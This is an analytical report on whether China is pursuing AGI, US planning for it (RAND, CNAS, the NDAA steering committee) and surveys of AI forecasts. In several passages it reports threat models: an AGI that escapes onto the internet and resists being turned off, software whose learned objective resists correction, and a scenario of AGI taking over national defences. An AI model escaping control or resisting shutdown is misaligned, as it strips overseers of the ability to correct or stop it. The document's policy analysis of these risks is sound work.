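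The obvious objection to ChinAI came from a reader who admired Ding's book but thought he had barely considered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Ding does mention the possibility and answers it with the OpenAI example, but this answer is limited because better AI might also do the clearing up and reorganising that slowed those engineers. Ding jokes that AGI has been two years away for as long as he has worked in the field, and he notes that Anthropic's chief executive had earlier predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027. Missed dates are a good reason to distrust a forecaster, but they don't show that AGI is far off.

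Ding's history also fits some uses of AI better than others. Electrifying a factory meant rebuilding it, but a small group can use a hacking model the day it downloads one. A slow national diffusion rate may therefore give the least protection against cyberattacks.

### A race among American companies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that the race to AGI is between American companies. Those companies are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AGI, and several of their leaders expect it within a few years.

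Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close. The advisers see current methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they would want it. They mainly want to move the economy away from low-cost exports, and they hope that AI will help. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large investment in a project like the Manhattan Project.

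On this account, American companies would keep racing even if every Chinese AI lab closed, because OpenAI would still fear losing to Google or Anthropic. Yet the companies cite China when they ask for lighter regulation, more power stations and access to copyrighted data.

The Wire China article also describes Chinese work on AI safety, including a new association of leading scientists and policy experts that launched in February 2025 with government support. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see this as an opening for cooperation with the United States. The safety work is weaker evidence about whether China is racing, because a government can worry about the dangers of a technology and still want it. Likewise, Anthropic warns about the dangers of AI more prominently than most companies while being one of the leaders in the race the article describes.

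### Open models and factory data

The USCC's own staff have paid more attention to the contest that Chan describes. Ngor Luong's staff paper appeared in March 2026, sixteen months after the commissioners called for an AGI programme, and does not replace their recommendation. Luong's main fear, unlike theirs, is that China could gain a lasting advantage in AI while its best models stay behind America's.

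The "two loops" of the title are ways that using AI could improve it. In the first, a Chinese company releases an open model, other developers adapt it, and everyone builds on the improved versions. Developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by the end of 2025. In the second, factories, warehouses and robots use AI and record what happens. Developers train better models on those records, which companies can put to more uses, producing more data. Small, specialised models connect the loops, because a company can cheaply adapt an open model to inspect products on an assembly line.

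Luong argues that American export controls are poorly suited to the second loop. They restrict the advanced chips needed to train the largest models, but a small inspection model does not need such chips. If most of the economic value of AI comes from small models like this, Washington may be focusing on the wrong part of the competition.

So far the second loop is largely a forecast. Luong's example from an intelligent factory in Guangdong is a quality inspection system that cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved about $140,000 a year, which does little to shift the balance of power. Tang Jie, who co-founded Zhipu, has complained that China's good data are "fragmented and scattered". Luong also reports that American chatbots and similar models received 93 per cent of worldwide visits to the leading models' websites in August 2025.

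Luong's paper also poses a serious problem for the sceptics. Many Chinese researchers think machines will need experience of the physical world to reach general intelligence, so they regard robots and other "embodied AI" as a likely route to AGI. The draft five-year plan lists embodied AI among the areas to promote while exploring paths to general AI. A policy of filling factories with intelligent robots looks like evidence that China wants practical AI, but it might also be an AGI strategy that needs fewer advanced chips. Luong thinks American policymakers have given this route too little attention.

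### The founders who do want AGI

The Chinese founders who are pursuing AGI say so openly. "Our destination is AGI," says DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Chan concedes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but he treats them as exceptions to the wider industry. Even if he is right, that may offer little reassurance, because only one company would need to succeed. Liang needs chips, but he does not need to persuade the government or outside investors to share his aim, because DeepSeek is funded by its parent company.

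Alibaba matters more to the argument about money, because it can afford very large data centres. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, was already calling AGI the company's ultimate goal in early 2025, arguing that wages make up half of the world's output and that AGI could do most of the work people are paid to do. In September 2025, less than two weeks after Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's article appeared, he told Alibaba's annual conference that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence.

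Wu rarely speaks in public, and a guest column in ChinaTalk took the speech as a possible sign that the mood in Chinese technology was changing. Afra Wang, who writes about Chinese AI, had previously seen a "faith gap" in the industry, where people constantly talked about AGI without believing in it. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), she called Wu China's first evangelist for superintelligence. Wu also had a commercial reason to promote it, since Alibaba sells the cloud computing that other developers would need to pursue it.

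The talk has spread since then. *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 post by jacquesthibs, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist regards recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs thinks Chinese AI companies are coming to believe in AGI, but not yet in superintelligence.

The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop its own goals during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not call for slowing down. Its warning makes it harder than it was in early 2025 to argue that the Party regards very powerful AI as science fiction, but it does not show that the Party plans to start an intelligence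 explosion.

### AGI on Beijing's agenda

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) makes the most direct case against the sceptics. It argues that Beijing has never had to choose between AGI and practical AI. Wide use of AI brings in money and political support, while frontier research gives China control of the underlying technology. If so, Beijing's desire for AI in factories and hospitals is not evidence for or against its also wanting AGI.

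The foundation dates official interest in general AI to the 2017 plan, which included general AI models and theory among its research areas. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020, with support from the city and the science ministry, to work on agents with the core mental abilities of humans. In 2023 the city published measures that called for exploring new paths to AGI, including robots and systems modelled on the brain. Shanghai launched its own programme in April 2025. That month Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. CSET's studies of Chinese scientific papers also support the claim that Chinese researchers are working towards AGI.

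The institute and the city programmes are good evidence that parts of the Chinese state fund AGI research. The evidence that AGI is central to national strategy is much weaker, because it depends on reading AGI into broader statements. Xi was talking about AI as a whole. The Jamestown Foundation treats the AI agents and large models in AI Plus as "applied AGI", but by that standard almost any ambitious AI policy would count as a race to AGI. The provincial competitions that Jamestown cites, in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, were for applications.

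In the August 2026 CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of China's aims and concludes that the truth is probably "a messy and still-developing mix" of them all. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities, but it is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and Stokes thinks it might never become one. This account fits the evidence better than the view that China is in a national sprint to AGI or the view that its officials are indifferent to it. Analysts need to keep checking Beijing's priorities, because a description from early 2025 may already be out of date.

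ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that a real change would bring both a new tone in public statements and a radical centralisation of resources. The tone has begun to change. There is less sign of centralisation, although the five-year plan calls for exploring very large computing clusters and for a national network to share computing power. Schaefer reads the network as an attempt to get more work out of scarce chips and to stop local officials from wasting money on unneeded data centres. Linking scattered data centres would help hospitals and factories run models, but it is a poor way to train a frontier model, which needs a huge number of chips working closely together. If the state built a cluster of that size and gave it to one developer, that would be much stronger evidence of an AGI programme than any public statement.

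## The case for preparing without knowing whether a race is on

Some analysts think the US government should prepare for AGI without waiting to find out whether China is trying to build it. They argue that AGI is plausible and could upset the balance of power. They do not claim to know when it will arrive or what it will do, so they recommend that Washington choose policies that would work under several outcomes.

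RAND has done much of the work on this approach through its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, launched in December 2023. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, treats AI that can replace or outdo people as a "technically credible possibility". They write that assuming the opposite would risk leaving the United States "intellectually bankrupt" if AGI ever arrived. CNAS (2025) also recommends starting from humility, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

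Expert forecasts of AGI vary too widely for a plan to rest on a single date. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, includes forecasts that differ by decades. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe thought AGI could emerge within five to ten years. Karl Mueller of RAND did not expect it before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away. The forecasts differ partly because the contributors defined AGI differently.

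If the Pentagon relied entirely on Brundage's date and Kreps turned out to be right, it would waste a lot of money. If it relied entirely on Kreps and Brundage turned out to be right, it could have no plan at all.

### RAND's five problems

In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine that a leading AI laboratory had announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. He then described five problems that AGI might cause.

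The most dramatic is a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would exploit an enemy's weaknesses so thoroughly that it could not strike back in kind. The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys all the other side's weapons before it can use them. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk Mitre gave to a Pentagon analysis programme three months later, notes that no such weapon existed.

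AGI could also shift national power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it at scale. Mitre points to contests such as hiding versus finding. If AI could reliably spot missile launchers in satellite images, for instance, a country that depended on hiding its launchers would become weaker even though nobody had invented a new weapon. Like Ding, Mitre thinks adopting a technology usually matters more than inventing it.

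Non-experts might use AGI to make weapons that cause mass casualties. Mitre describes a "malicious mentor" that explains each step of, for example, writing destructive malware. He accepts that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it, but AI agents may also help with some of the building. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND volume, expects non-experts' ability to make such weapons to be one of AGI's biggest effects on physical security. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly germ, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

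AI systems might also act on their own. Mitre imagines an AGI that is good at programming, escapes onto the internet and resists being turned off. Less dramatic failures could also matter in war. According to CNAS (2026), inaccurate logistics software wastes some supplies, but software that has learned the wrong objective makes errors that all push in the same direction and may resist correction.

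The remaining problem is instability on the way to AGI. A government might attack first if it believed, even mistakenly, that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Mitre says leaders' beliefs about AGI could become as important as the technology.

In a recorded version of his testimony, Mitre also said that officials need to understand the technology, partly because the government isn't developing it. He said military operators need enough computing power to experiment with it, and the government needs plans for events such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead.

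RAND rehearses events like these in its "Day After AGI" exercises, where participants play senior National Security Council officials and recommend a response. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of these exercises built around a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Each exercise starts with an acute crisis that is also a sign of where AI may be heading.

### When solving one problem worsens another

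Mitre warned the SMA audience that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. Sabotage is the clearest example. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* discusses "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a proposal under which states would sabotage any rival that raced towards a monopoly on powerful AI. Its proponents hope that it would also hold back projects likely to lose control of their own systems. But both sides would constantly be in danger of pre-emptive attack, so a policy meant to address wonder weapons and runaway AI would increase instability.

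Moving fast creates a similar conflict, because it may help American forces adopt AI before China's do but leaves less time to discover that a system has learned the wrong goal. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote in a January 2026 memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the memo as a sign of how the Pentagon will probably weigh speed against security.

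Kreps likes the Trump administration's support for open-weight models because outsiders can examine them, which makes rivals less likely to misjudge each other. But openness also adds to the danger of hacking, because attackers can use the models too.

Mueller also found conflicts between ways of discouraging an attack on a country's AI industry. The government can protect the industry, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival. It might leave some data centres exposed to reassure the rival, but then it cannot fully protect them. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but also make the rival more capable. Threatening to retaliate does little to deter sabotage or hacking if the attacker expects to stay hidden.

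Some measures, such as better ways to trace a cyberattack and spare capacity at a second site, avoid most of these conflicts because they threaten nobody. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy based on resilience. If the American AI industry could keep working through an attack, a rival would gain less by launching one. Resilience would also be useful in a war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AGI, so it is a good example of a policy that works under several outcomes.

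The drawback is that duplicate facilities and tighter security slow companies down, and people who think everything depends on being first will be the least willing to accept a delay.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) see two of the planners' aims as dependent on each other. People need institutions that let them keep meaningful control over their lives alongside advanced AI, and they can build them only if relations between rival powers are stable enough.

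### Turning a lead into power

The USCC's commissioners assumed that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting power. In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS argues that the country would still have to convert the technology into power, and that this might sometimes fail entirely. The country would need to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a lower cost than the alternatives.

CNAS describes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

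1. Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity.
2. More influence over the world's information.
3. New military capabilities.
4. Large-scale misalignment or loss of control.
5. Political effects that follow from the technology.

Developing AGI first would not always help. A country that lost control of its own AGI could be worse off than a rival that had none, and AGI might also cause serious political unrest at home. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society partly for that reason.

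CNAS also divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. The period when one country is close may be the most dangerous because, as Mueller points out, a state that expects to lose may be tempted to attack while it still can. A country that already had AGI might also attack to protect its monopoly.

If AGI arrived gradually or out of sight, a government might be unsure which of these phases it was in, and a plan meant for the day China reached AGI would have no obvious starting point. CNAS therefore wants the United States to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models. It also recommends an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing AGI, alongside talks with China about the technology. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi told their officials to set up a channel for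 AI talks. CNAS expects rivalry and coordination to conflict permanently, and thinks policymakers will have to accept that.

A "splendid" first cyber strike, which would disable every system the enemy could use to hit back, would be a very fast way to turn AGI into power. The attacker would have to reach even the systems that were disconnected from the internet, and the potential gain would have to be worth the risk of missing one.

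Fearon explains how hard this would be against a country with nuclear weapons. A cyberattack on its command systems would probably disable them only for a time, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombing or overthrow the government. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a realistic rehearsal, and even an AGI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could disconnect more systems, add decoys and move its weapons around at random. Even an excellent missile defence would not protect the attacker from a bomb smuggled into one of its cities.

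North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon thinks its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. A neighbour that grew much richer through AGI would still face those nuclear forces. He concludes that wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

Fearon's argument leaves some room for a first-mover advantage. Better targeting could help a country seize disputed territory, and he mentions that China might try to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He says little about lost markets, which nuclear weapons do not protect. He gives good reasons to doubt the commissioners' "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if it means conquest, but if it means a permanently smaller share of the world economy, the risk depends more on how quickly others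 could copy AGI and put it to use.

Mitre's own testimony contains some of this doubt. If adoption matters more than invention, the country that builds AGI first may not gain the most from it. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly argues that AGI could cause a strategic surprise only if its uses had become part of military capabilities. Fearon argues that an AGI might have brilliant ideas for a drone swarm, but somebody would still have to build the factories and train the forces.

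### What hacking in 2026 suggests

A short AI lead seems most likely to matter in hacking, because software needs no new factories. Some former officials see Anthropic's Mythos Preview as proof that the lead matters. NonZero Newsletter, which criticizes this view, quotes two of them. Ben Buchanan said that talking about Mythos had reaffirmed the importance of an American lead in AI, and Michael Sulmeyer wanted the country's offensive cyber operators to extend their lead. Chris McGuire, who served with them in the Biden administration, wrote in the *Financial Times* that "the consequences of losing the AI arms race are no longer theoretical". He called for even tighter limits on chip exports.

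The events of 2026 support the more modest conclusion that an intelligence agency could steal a great deal if it had such a model months before its rivals. But Zhipu's model roughly matched Mythos Preview within five months, if the American developer's finding is right. A government planning a splendid strike would have had only that long to find every way an enemy could retaliate and become confident it had missed none.

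McGuire calls these models decisive tools for both attack and defence, and Fearon thinks the net effect is unclear if both sides have similar ones. He adds that commanders who suspect an enemy has broken into their systems may hesitate to begin a complicated operation, which could be a mild force for peace. He worries more about a one-sided lead, because a country that could clean out its own networks and disable the enemy's communications at the same time might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while. The five-month gap is also measured between models that developers have disclosed, and a secret one could be further ahead.

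The break-ins at South Korean banks look more like an example of the danger from widely available AI than of a wonder weapon, because the DeepSeek model reportedly involved would have been available whichever country was ahead.

### How RAND's contributors judge a race

The contributors to the RAND volume agree that competition over AGI could be dangerous, but they disagree about why.

| Contributor | Main danger | Advice |
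|---|---|---|
| Kreps | A long period in which rivals cannot judge each other's progress | Move quickly and openly |
| Brundage | Companies and governments cutting corners on safety | Agree on standards, verify them and penalise violations |
| Fearon | Terrorists with more powerful weapons, and campaigns that destroy trust | Avoid panic and cooperate to keep dangerous abilities from spreading |
| Mueller | A preventive attack by a country that fears losing | Reduce vulnerabilities, avoid overselling AGI and talk to China |
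| Vaynman and Volpe | Military AI that nobody can tell apart from civilian AI | Have the leading countries and companies enforce visible differences |

None of them recommends a crash programme like the USCC's. Kreps comes closest, since she thinks a faster race could be safer. In her view, governments miscalculate when they cannot tell what a rival has or wants, so a long approach to AGI would mean more years of danger. Once AGI arrived, it could help leaders see how an opponent might interpret a blockade or sanctions. But she assumes rivals can see roughly how much computing power each side uses and how well its models perform. She concedes that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not.

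Brundage doubts that competitors will be so careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a safety policy that let the company relax its safeguards if others did. By 2025, outside testers often got a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. Better testing methods might explain some of the change, but Brundage points out that companies were still releasing models with problems they could easily have found. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate a clash before any human understands it.

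Kreps's argument depends on the race being both fast and open, and Brundage's evidence suggests that haste makes companies less careful. It is less clear whether haste also makes them more secretive, a question the volume's editors say could decide between Kreps and Brundage.

Brundage would have inspectors verify safety standards, partly by tracking advanced chips, much as international inspectors track nuclear material. Vaynman and Volpe think the nuclear comparison fails because a visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's other weapons, while an inspector who could examine its AI models might learn military and commercial secrets. They would prefer that an "AI cartel" of leading governments and companies require military systems to carry a digital watermark or run on separate hardware. As a precedent, they cite long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers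 deployed in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, and outsiders could tell the two apart.

This plan's weakness is that a government with something to hide could leave off the watermark. Silos worked as a signal because the superpowers wanted them anyway, to protect their missiles. An AI marking that served no purpose for its owner would be much easier to drop.

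### What Congress has ordered

Congress has made planning for AGI a legal duty. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the defence secretary to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

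The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must forecast the technologies that could lead to them, such as AI agents and chips modelled on the brain. It must also work out how commanders would oversee and override advanced AI.

It must assess how foreign rivals may use AI, "including any pursuit or development" of AGI, and develop ways to defend against that use. The word "any" leaves open whether any rival is pursuing AGI. The section does not name China.

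The bill also does not define AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, a news report on the bill, borrowed a definition from IBM. Two members could therefore agree that China was pursuing AGI but mean quite different things by the term.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary's report on its findings is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon has to publish all of it except any classified annex. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

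It is unclear whether the committee has ever met. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up on time or held a first meeting, though Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth in March to ask about its plans. The lack of public evidence proves little, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step.

Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee could become a "box-checking exercise". Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and its members already have demanding jobs. They may send subordinates who can draft a report but cannot settle a disagreement between the services. Even if the committee started promptly, it might meet only three or four times before the report was due. It could be most useful in the eleven months after that, when it could put its findings into practice, but the law sets no further deadlines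 for that work.

In June 2026, Harrigan (2026) made a more ambitious proposal in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, asking the House to add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Pentagon's chief AI officer would define several tiers of AGI, run war games and prepare plans for a crisis. The officer would also study whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure, centralised project, an idea fairly close to the USCC's earlier proposal.

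Harrigan's text defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts in a wide range of fields, including cyberattack, persuasion and self-improvement. It would create a permanent team to study Chinese AI, with access to classified intelligence and a requirement to produce assessments at least once a year. At least half the technical staff working on AGI preparedness would need graduate-level training or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, which addresses some of the doubts about a committee of busy generals.

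It is unclear what became of the amendment. When Basumallik and colleagues described the House and Senate committees' versions of the bill in July, they mentioned provisions on autonomous weapons, buying AI and adversaries' AI capabilities, but no AGI initiative.

### When a contingency becomes an assumption

Planning for a threat can gradually persuade people that the threat is real. Harrigan's amendment shows how this might happen. Section 1535 refers to "any pursuit" of AGI by adversaries, whereas Harrigan would have a team report continuously on "the progress of the People's Republic of China" in developing AGI and advanced AI for military and intelligence use. A team with that job would find it awkward to keep reporting that China had no AGI programme.

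News coverage can also make a warning sound stronger. Mitre told senators that AGI "might" produce a wonder weapon. The Washington Times (2025) opened its story by saying RAND was warning lawmakers to prepare for the sudden emergence of such weapons, although it quoted him saying "might" further down.

Scenarios have a similar effect, because the details that make a story vivid also make it less probable. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, which Marine Corps University Press published in February 2026, imagines an American AGI taking over the country's defences on 27 May 2030 and a Chinese AGI responding within 12 hours. A reader could easily forget that the story assumes a Chinese AGI and offers no evidence that one is coming. RAND's exercises carry some of this risk, since officials must suppose that a crisis has happened in order to rehearse it.

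The planners reply that preparing for something is different from predicting it. Mitre and Predd acknowledge that the timing, technology and consequences are uncertain, and say their initiative depends on disagreement. The RAND volume includes such disagreement. Fearon rejects the idea that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence, and Mueller warns the United States against overselling AGI's military potential to a rival that already feels insecure. Some of the initiative's donors, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, have long supported work on the dangers of AI, but RAND says donors have no influence on its findings.

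This reply works well for measures that would be useful even without a Chinese AGI, such as tracing cyberattacks better or learning how the Pentagon's own AI systems fail. It is less convincing for a secret national AGI project or a plan to sabotage Chinese laboratories, since either could do harm if the threat turned out to be imaginary. Officials could reduce that risk by writing down in advance what evidence would lead them to drop a plan, and by setting an end date. Congress will have to decide whether to keep the steering committee after 2027, whereas Harrigan's text sets no end date for his initiative.

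## Whether Chinese experts are more optimistic than American ones

Optimism about AI among Chinese experts could mean that they expect AGI soon, that they think AI will do more good than harm, or that they expect China to overtake the United States. An expert can hold one of these views without the others. A researcher in Beijing might expect AGI within ten years, but fear the result and assume that an American company will build it. Analysts who treat Chinese optimism as a clue to Beijing's intentions need to know which of these views the experts hold.

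The best-supported difference is that people in China expect more good from AI than Americans do. Most of the evidence comes from students and the general public, though, and the gap among researchers looks much smaller. Researchers who studied in Asia have repeatedly given earlier dates for human-level AI than those who studied in North America. But many of those who studied in Asia work elsewhere, and a survey of people in China gives little sign that respondents expect human-level AI especially soon. Some of China's leading developers doubt that a Chinese company will take the lead in AI in the next few years.

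### When researchers expect human-level AI

The most striking figures on timing are ten years old. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a spring 2016 survey of researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21 per cent) replied.

Grace and her co-authors asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. This is a demanding version of AGI. They gave some respondents dates and asked for the probability that it would exist by then, and gave others probabilities and asked for the dates. They then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

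The average forecast reached a 50 per cent chance after 45 years for the whole group, 30 years for respondents from Asia and 74 years for those from North America. The medians for China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, were even further apart, at 28 and 76 years. Senior and often-cited researchers gave much the same dates as everyone else.

The survey also asked about jobs. The table shows how many years after 2016 respondents expected there to be a 50 per cent chance that machines could do the work better and more cheaply.

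| What machines could do | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 30 | 74 |
| Every occupation | 104 | 169 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 124 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 20 |
| Truck driver | 10 | 11 |

Regional forecasts are almost the same for when machines will replace truck drivers, the most familiar case of automation at the time, and differ most on the most abstract questions. The order of the regions can also change. Europeans expected machines to replace AI researchers in 80 years, sooner than either of the other groups did.

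The first two rows give the strongest reason not to read the survey's dates precisely. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too, so the two questions should get similar answers. Yet respondents as a whole gave 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations, a difference of 77 years, compared with 44 between Asia and North America. Asian respondents asked about occupations gave a later date than North Americans asked about tasks. The regional difference may still be real, because it appears under both wordings, but the answers depend too much on wording for 28 years or 76 to count as a considered national forecast.

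"Chinese" also had an unusual meaning in this survey. Grace and colleagues inferred respondents' country of origin from where they took their first degree, and they note that many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad to study or work. A Peking University graduate employed in California counted as Chinese, while a Chinese citizen who had gone to college in Ohio counted as American. The survey is therefore some evidence of how views differ by place of education, but much weaker evidence of what experts who work in China and might advise its government think.

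### What later surveys found

A second group, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), repeated the exercise in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*. They contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and used forecasts from 296 of them. They asked about a somewhat easier target, machines that could do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them.

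Respondents who had studied in Asia gave timelines 49 per cent shorter than those who had studied in North America. This seems to confirm the earlier result, but Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites their finding to add a warning. They tested many characteristics at once, which usually makes a few seem to matter by chance, and none of their results on what predicts timelines would survive a standard correction for this. When they added features of the questionnaire to the analysis, they reported that only the wording of the question had a significant effect, although their estimate for Asia hardly changed. Respondents asked to name dates for given probabilities had timelines 57 per cent shorter than those asked to give probabilities for set dates.

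The 2019 survey also shows how quickly the 2016 forecasts went out of date. In those three years, before ChatGPT was released, researchers brought forward their date for an AI-written bestseller by about 25 years. Their date for AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard American mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved forward by 29 years.

Two larger surveys followed in 2022 and 2023, with 738 and 2,778 respondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that people who had studied in Asia again expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America. In the 2023 survey, they expected it 11 years earlier than respondents from all other regions combined.

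The 44-year and 11-year gaps measure different things, so they don't show that the gap shrank. The later figure compares Asia with everyone else, including Europeans, whose dates in 2016 tended to fall between the Asian and North American ones. Pooling Europeans with North Americans makes the difference smaller.

The 11-year gap associated with an Asian education is also smaller than the differences associated with question wording and survey date. In 2023, researchers asked to name a date put the 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for set dates put it 34 years away. A little over a year of progress in AI also brought the overall forecast forward by 13 years, from 2060 in the previous survey to 2047.

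Grace and colleagues published these results in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023 and earlier, before many of the advances that have since led people to bring their forecasts forward. The results also treat Asia as a whole, grouping graduates of Chinese universities with those of Indian, Japanese and South Korean ones, so the 2023 result cannot show how far China differs from the United States.

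### A survey of people in China

The survey in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) comes closer to the right population. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. His team collected 1,032 valid responses in China between May and July 2021. They asked about "strong AI", which covers both human-level AI and superintelligence.

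More than three-quarters of the participants who worked in AI thought strong AI was achievable. Among all participants, though, more expected it after 2050 than before, and most thought it would not arrive within ten years. The sample included 63 people with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies. Only three of them, about 5 per cent, thought that AI able to cope with the outside world could reach human level by 2030, while 21 per cent thought it would get no further than the level of a fruit fly.

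Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI somewhat later than scholars abroad, the opposite of what the conference surveys suggest. Their evidence is weak. They found that 89 per cent of participants chose some date from a list whose last option was "after 2120", and they compared this with a foreign survey in which AI scholars gave 2109 as the date for a 90 per cent chance of strong AI. The two numbers are not comparable, because "after 2120" could mean 2121 or the year 3000.

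The 89 per cent figure includes everyone who chose any date for strong AI, even 2030. *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), a Jamestown Foundation article, instead reports that around 90 per cent of participants believed strong AI would appear only after 2120. The confusing wording of Zeng and Sun's own summary could explain the mistake. An American who read only the Jamestown article would think that nearly all Chinese experts had ruled out AGI in their lifetimes.

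The survey has other limits. Only 29 per cent of participants were AI scholars or developers. The team found many of the rest by sharing a link on WeChat, China's main messaging app, so the sample is not representative of any profession. The researchers also point out that in 2021 few people in China had thought much about AGI.

Given these limits, the Chinese survey and the conference surveys may not conflict much. The Chinese median in the 2016 survey works out at 2044, which is not far from "after 2050" given how inconsistently people answer such questions. The Americans of 2016 were the outliers, with a median of 2092. The early gap may therefore have reflected unusual American caution more than Chinese enthusiasm, and much has happened since then to make Americans less cautious.

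### Whether AI will do more good than harm

Public opinion in the two countries differs much more clearly on benefits. An Ipsos poll in 2022 found that 78 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, against 35 per cent of Americans. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a 2026 article republished from the *New York Times*, cites a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69 per cent of people in China and 35 per cent of Americans said the benefits outweighed the risks. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 shows that more than 85 per cent of people in China see more benefit than harm, compared with less than 45 per cent in the United States.

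The polls asked different questions, so changes from one poll to the next mean little. But the gap is between 34 and 43 percentage points in every poll, which is hard to attribute to wording.

Chinese students at elite universities are similarly positive. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, where many future leaders of Chinese companies and ministries study. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. Only 17 per cent thought it could threaten humanity's existence. In an American poll with similar wording, 44 per cent of adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction, although another pollster got lower figures when it asked about extinction within specific periods.

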